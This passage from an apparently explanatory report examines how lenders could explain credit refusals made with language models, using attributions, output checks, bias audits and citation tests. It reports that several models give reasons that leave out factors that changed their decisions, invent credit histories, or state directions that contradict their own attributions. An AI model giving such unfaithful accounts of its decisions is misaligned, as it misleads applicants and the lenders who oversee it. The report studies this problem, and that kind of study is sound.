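When the prompt contained only the borrower's details and the estimated risk, the language models had to infer the four most important features. On average, 6 to 23 percent of their choices were correct, compared with about 17 percent for random choice. Adding two solved examples to the prompt raised the range to 18 to 52 percent. The models mostly named features that sound important in lending, which is a poor way to identify the features a particular credit model relied on.

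The low scores for the logistic regression may be partly due to how Geng and colleagues calculated the correct ranking. They multiplied each coefficient by the borrower's value, which uses zero as the reference for every feature. Unless they had first centered the values on an average, this would compare borrowers with someone whose credit score is zero, and a different ranking from a language model might have been more sensible. Even so, the result for the tree-based model, where they used SHAP, was not much better.

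### Checking the text against the numbers

After a language model writes a letter, the lender can compare it with the attributions. Pratama and Tseng recommend checking that every factor in the letter was in the list the model was given, that the direction of each factor is right, and that the letter mentions the largest factor. Their own example fails all three checks. If a letter fails, they want the lender to send a fixed template instead.

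Before software can automatically check a generated explanation against the attributions, it has to work out what the sentences mean. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026), a language model extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the text. An ordinary program then compares these with the SHAP table and reports any errors, and the language model rewrites the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, two rounds of corrections reduced the number of faulty texts from 30 to 3 out of 100.

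Adding a style-editing step undid most of this improvement, leaving 28 faulty texts in one version. The language model that edited for style sometimes suggested regrouping the features or reversing a direction so that the text made more sense. A lender that wants both good style and accuracy should therefore check the text against the table last.

The extraction is fairly dependable. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues found that it caught errors in all 60 texts written from deliberately scrambled tables. It also flagged 8 of 60 texts that people had written from correct tables, and 7 of those 8 did contain mistakes or ambiguous wording, so explanations would still need checking if a person wrote them instead of a language model.

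Asking a second language model to judge the whole text is riskier. In the study by Mermigkis and colleagues, 209 of the 940 texts from the best writing model were faulty. The best checking model rejected 182 of these according to the results table, or 164 according to the discussion. Even if 182 is correct, about 1 in 27 of the texts it approved was faulty. Another checking model caught only 9 of the 209.

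### What the checks take for granted

A text passes all of these checks if it matches the table of attributions, even if those attributions describe the credit model incorrectly.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues gave language models SHAP tables in which they had reversed every sign and the order of the features. The models mostly repeated the false directions, and a check that compares the prose with the table would have approved them. But in 15 to 31 percent of cases, the models changed a direction back to the original, apparently because the table was implausible. The check would have rejected these true statements, because it can't distinguish a model's corrections from its errors.

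A table can also be misleading without containing an error. In the income and debt example, debt received 0 points when the reference person had the same debt. A letter that called income the only reason would match that table, and rewording the letter would not alert the applicant to the debt. As Shanklin and colleagues read the rule, US lenders must also give reasons that are accurate about the model, so passing the check is not enough.

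To test the attributions, the lender has to use the credit model that made the decision. Pratama and Tseng did this well by computing SHAP values for the whole combined model instead of one of its five components.

Even correct attributions can hide where a score came from. In Pratama and Tseng's model, a record of past default ranked sixteenth of 17 features, while the loan's grade ranked second. They say the grade depends partly on past defaults. A letter that named the grade and left out the defaults would be accurate about the model, but it would not tell an applicant that an old default had led to their poor grade.

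Language models also add statements that aren't in the attributions, particularly advice. In the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues, one letter by Claude Sonnet 4.6 got full marks for values, directions and ranks, but it also told an applicant with a 70 percent estimated risk that the most effective step would be to ask for a loan of about 18 months instead of 48. The prompt contained no estimate for an 18-month loan, so the language model had no information on whether the change would be enough to meet the lender's limit of 25 percent.

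## A language model that decides and states its own reasons

A lender could also give a language model the application and ask it for both the decision and the reasons. The reasons would then come from the same system that made the decision, but they might not include what affected the decision.

### The same mortgage application in two neighborhoods

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, tested this on US mortgage applications from 2023 that lenders had refused, all for homes in neighborhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. For each application, they made a second version with the same applicant but the details of a mostly White neighborhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area, giving 8,373 pairs from five states.

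The prompt listed the applicant's income, the loan amount, the debt-to-income ratio, the loan as a percentage of the property's value, and the neighborhood's relative income and percentage of minority residents. Only the two neighborhood figures differed within a pair. Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters approved or denied each version. When they denied one, they chose reasons from the nine codes that lenders use to tell the government why they denied a loan.

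Agarwal and colleagues compared the versions separately for each state and minority group, which makes 15 comparisons per model:

| Model | Average gap in refusal rates | Comparisons with more refusals for the minority version | Comparisons with more reasons for the minority version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 points | 15 | 14 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 points | 13 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 points | 11 | 8 |
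| Mistral-7B | 0.6 points | 2 | 12 |

The last two columns count only statistically significant differences, and the last covers only applications that the model refused in both versions.

The largest gap was for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1 refused 54.7 percent of the minority versions and 34.0 percent of the White ones. Changing only the neighborhood details would therefore have gotten at least 77 of those 373 applicants approved. None of the nine codes mentions the neighborhood, so the model had no specific code for the true reason. Earnest's employees had the same problem because their menu of reasons lacked the educational factors.

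Mistral's stated reasons differed between the minority and White versions of applications, though an audit of its refusal rates would have found almost nothing wrong. Among applications from a Hispanic neighborhood in New York where it refused both versions, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the minority version and 2.56 for the White one. It chose "Other" for 51 percent of the minority versions and 8 percent of the White ones. Those percentages come from fewer than 80 applications, but "Other" was significantly more common for the minority version in 11 of the 15 comparisons. Regulation B requires specific reasons, and "Other" gives an applicant nothing to fix or dispute.

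Some of the reasons had no basis in the application. For Black neighborhoods in Georgia, the finance model cited credit history in 52.6 percent of the minority versions and 45.9 percent of the White ones, although the prompt contained no credit history. The difference suggests bias, but both figures should be zero. Comparing the reasons with the application is enough to catch this mistake, without an attribution.

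Telling the models to be fair did not reliably help. Telling Llama-3.1 to ignore the neighborhood reduced its average gap to 5.6 points, but the model then cited credit history more often for the minority version in 10 comparisons. When the prompt told Qwen to obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, its gap rose to 6.8 points. It also gave minority versions fewer specific reasons and "Other" more often than White versions in all 15 comparisons.

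The prompts did not include credit scores or savings, so the models may have relied on the neighborhood more than they would with a full application. Agarwal and colleagues also used a prompt format different from the ones the models were trained on, which may have weakened the fairness instructions. Lenders are also more likely to use larger models than these.

### What stronger models leave out

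*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. A language model suggested attributes that might matter and wrote two versions of each application that differed in one of them. The researchers reported an attribute if it significantly changed approval rates but the written reasoning cited it in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

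Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the version it refused, but judged that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio in the version it approved. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only that one.

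Five of the seven models favored women by about two points, and two favored applications written in a formal tone by three or four points. The effects are smaller than those in the mortgage study, and the racial effects are in the opposite direction, favoring minority applicants. The two studies used different models, applications and signals of race, so a lender has to test its own model rather than assume it has either bias.

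The method probably misses some cases because it counts an attribute as cited even if the model mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast often dismissed attributes this way, for example by calling an applicant's background irrelevant to underwriting, and such a denial could be false.

Stated reasons can be incomplete and still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one answer helps others predict its answers to similar cases. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions about health, income and other subjects, but not lending. If $a_0$ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and $a_1$ the accuracy with it, their measure is

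$$\frac{a_1-a_0}{1-a_0}$$

which is the share of the errors that the explanation removes. If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, the explanation has removed 30 percent of the errors. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 percent.

Most of this benefit remained when Mayne and colleagues replaced the models' explanations with ones by other companies' models that had given the same answer. The Claude models' score fell only from 30.2 to 28.0 percent, and the GPT-5 models' from 35.9 to 31.7 percent. A model's own explanations do seem to include some information about its decisions that outsiders lack, but any capable model could supply most of what helped.

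Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five models making predictions got the next case wrong. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not actively intervene. It chose to swerve when the sexes were reversed. A refused applicant can't tell whether their explanation is misleading in this way.

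### Stated directions and computed ones

Attributions are another way to check the reasons a model states. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, published in December 2025, four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters predicted bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring professional licenses. When the models also had to explain their answers, the direction they stated for a feature's effect matched the direction in their SHAP values for 29 to 57 percent of features on average, depending on the model. Random answers would match for 33 percent.

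This is weaker evidence against stated reasons than it looks. The question was about a feature's general impact on "the classification task", not about any particular applicant, so a model could answer "positive" because the feature is useful for the task. Still, the result shows that a model's general description of a feature cannot replace testing how the model uses it.

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, October 2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, compared three open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to LightGBM, a program that builds decision trees, on records from the US lending platform LendingClub. Similar features, such as the loan's grade and the borrower's income, had high importance in all four systems. But a higher interest rate raised the predicted chance of repayment in LightGBM and lowered it in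 all three language models.

The language models' direction is more intuitive, but LightGBM's isn't necessarily wrong. The data also includes the loan's grade, which already reflects much of the risk behind a high interest rate. LightGBM may be using the rate to correct the grade, like the suppressor in the December balance example. Disagreement with a classical model therefore doesn't prove that a language model's reasons are false.

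A contradiction within one model is more serious. Google's Gemma-2-9B stated that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely, but according to its SHAP values, high ratios raised its estimate of the likelihood of repayment. A lender that relied on Gemma's statement could refuse someone because of a high ratio that had counted in their favor.

Attributions can also reveal a factor that few people would think to ask about. In *Accept or Deny?* (August 2025), Azime, Kanubala and colleagues gave open models loan applications from Ghana, Germany and the United States. They computed attributions for some of the medium-sized models by replacing parts of an application with values from other applications. In the US data, the loan's identification number, such as LP002101, influenced most decisions.

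Azime and colleagues call their attribution results inconclusive and show only two US applications in detail. But the finding illustrates a risk of using language models for such decisions. A scorecard uses only the columns its developer chose, whereas anything in a prompt can affect a language model's answer. If the number was a principal reason for a refusal, US law would require the lender to name it in the letter. The letter would be accurate but useless, so the lender should delete the number and decide the case again.

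### Attributions for text and random outputs

Computing attributions is harder when the input is text. The way someone divides the text into features matters, and its layout can too. Azime and colleagues found that presenting the same facts as a list, a table or a sentence changed how well the models predicted repayment.

Deleting a feature can also make the document incomplete. If the software removes the line with the applicant's income, the model may refuse the application because that line is missing, and the attribution then partly measures this effect. Inserting another person's income avoids the problem, but the new figure may not fit the rest of the text. Mayne and colleagues avoided artificial edits by comparing real records that differed in at most two features, but a lender may have no record that close to a particular applicant's.

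Language models also usually choose each word at random from a set of likely ones, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, November 2025) shows that this randomness can break the Shapley value's guarantee that the shares add up to the total.

The income and debt example shows why. The risk was 0 for the reference, 10 with only a low income, 20 with only high debt, and 50 with both. The calculation uses the 10 twice, once as the effect of income and once as the starting point for adding debt. Suppose a language model produces these scores, and answers 10 the first time and 16 the second:

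- Income gets ½(10 − 0) + ½(50 − 20) = 20.
- Debt gets ½(20 − 0) + ½(50 − 16) = 27.

The shares add up to 47 instead of 50. Naudot and colleagues restore the guarantee by storing the first answer to each prompt and reusing it. If the stored answer is 10, income gets 20 and debt gets 30. If it is 16, they get 23 and 27. Both pairs add up to 50, so readers can't tell from the total that another run could have produced different shares. Naudot and colleagues acknowledge that storing answers can make the model look less random than it is. Averaging many answers to each prompt gives steadier shares but requires more model calls.

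Naudot and colleagues also tried varying only a few neighboring features at a time to reduce the number of prompts. But this method can give different shares to two features that have the same effect, and the shares may not add up. AlMarri and colleagues used a sampling method that needed about 440 model runs per applicant for 21 features.

A lender can avoid much of the randomness by reading the model's probabilities directly. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a mortgage test that allows the model only two answers, approve or deny, and uses the scores it assigns to each. The lender can then compute attributions for the probability of denial. These attributions explain the lender's real decisions only if it makes them the same way. A model that first writes out its reasoning may reach a different decision, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that even asking a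 model for an explanation can influence its prediction.

If the lender samples the decision from the model, chance is part of the cause. An applicant whom the model refuses in 60 percent of runs might have been approved on another run, and they could not learn this from any list of features.

### Does a cited passage explain the answer?

Many systems search a collection of documents, add the most relevant passages to the prompt, and have the language model cite them in its answer. This is called *retrieval-augmented generation*. A lender using it could cite a bank statement or a page of its lending policy when refusing a loan.

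A citation can be correct without being faithful. It is correct if the cited passage supports the statement, but *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls it faithful only if the passage influenced the statement. A model can answer from what it learned in training and then cite a passage that happens to agree.

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested this by changing facts in the passages. If a passage says a bridge opened in 1932 and the researchers change the date to 1958, a model that still answers 1932 must have used its memory. Six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters answered from memory for 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the claims that could be classified. The four larger models attached citations to 89 to 100 percent of these answers, about as often as to answers from the passages.

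The rates depend on the size of the change. For the largest model, the rate was 8.5 percent when the dates moved by a few years and 17.6 percent when they moved by more than a century, presumably because an absurd date is easier to reject.

The usual automatic check tests whether a passage supports the claim, and it did no better than chance at identifying answers the model gave from memory. *Context attribution* is meant to measure the passage's influence, by deleting parts of the supplied text and recording how much less likely the answer becomes. Removing one passage at a time scored only 0.54 to 0.67 on AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. Deletion is a poor test when the model has already learned the fact, because the model can give the same answer with or without the passage. Changing the fact in the passage reveals more, because the answer then shows which version the model used.

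*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) found that citations can follow superficial similarities in wording. The model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model gave the same answer but cited the summary.

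Such additions moved the citation in 9 to 15 percent of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3 percent on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model with further training in finding correct answers did no better overall. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. Their test shows that planted words can move these citations, but not that the original citations were wrong. All of their models had 7 billion parameters, and neither study used loan files.

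For a lender, a model's memory is a bigger problem with rules than with personal facts, because the model is unlikely to have learned an applicant's salary in training but may have learned an outdated lending rule. Suppose the bank has raised its maximum debt-to-income ratio from 40 to 45 percent, and the model refuses someone at 43 percent while citing the current policy. Anyone who reads the cited page will find the error. If the policy still set the limit at 40 percent, it would matter much less whether the model had read the rule or remembered it, because the rule would apply either way.

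### What a lender could put in the letter

A language model's statement of its reasons is not enough for a US refusal letter, which must name the factors the lender actually considered. The mortgage models' stated reasons included credit histories that were not in their input, and stronger models' reasons left out attributes that had changed their decisions. For the same reason, such a statement is also not enough to meet the EU court's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied".

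A stated reason could still be a useful first draft. The lender would check that the fact is in the application and is true, then change it and rerun the model with the same prompt. If the letter cites a debt-to-income ratio of 48 percent, and the model approves the application at 35 percent, the lender has good evidence that the ratio mattered. The lender should also change facts that the letter doesn't mention, including the neighborhood. If one of those changes also reverses the decision, the letter is incomplete and the lender may have a discrimination problem. The lender would also have to test combinations of facts, as the housing case showed.

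Attributions come closest to what US law already accepts from scoring models. The lender would have to compute them on the model that made the decision, using the full prompt, a fixed model version, a stated reference, and probabilities instead of sampled answers. Under those conditions, there is no obvious legal reason to treat them differently from the Wells Fargo values. But the studies of loan attributions used open models with at most 9 billion parameters or reported inconclusive results, so they offer little evidence that attributions would work with the models a lender would now choose.

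A citation helps justify a refusal if a person confirms that the cited policy contains the rule and that the applicant's documents meet the rule's conditions, but it doesn't show that the rule caused the refusal.

The lender could avoid most of these difficulties by using the language model only to read the documents. The model would extract the applicant's income and debts, the applicant would confirm the figures, and a points table would decide. The reasons would then come from the table. In AlMarri and colleagues' comparison, dividing the work this way would probably not have reduced accuracy, since LightGBM ranked 73 of 100 pairs of borrowers correctly and the best language model 67. Current language models may do better, but a lender that wants one to make the decision should first show that it predicts repayment better than the table.
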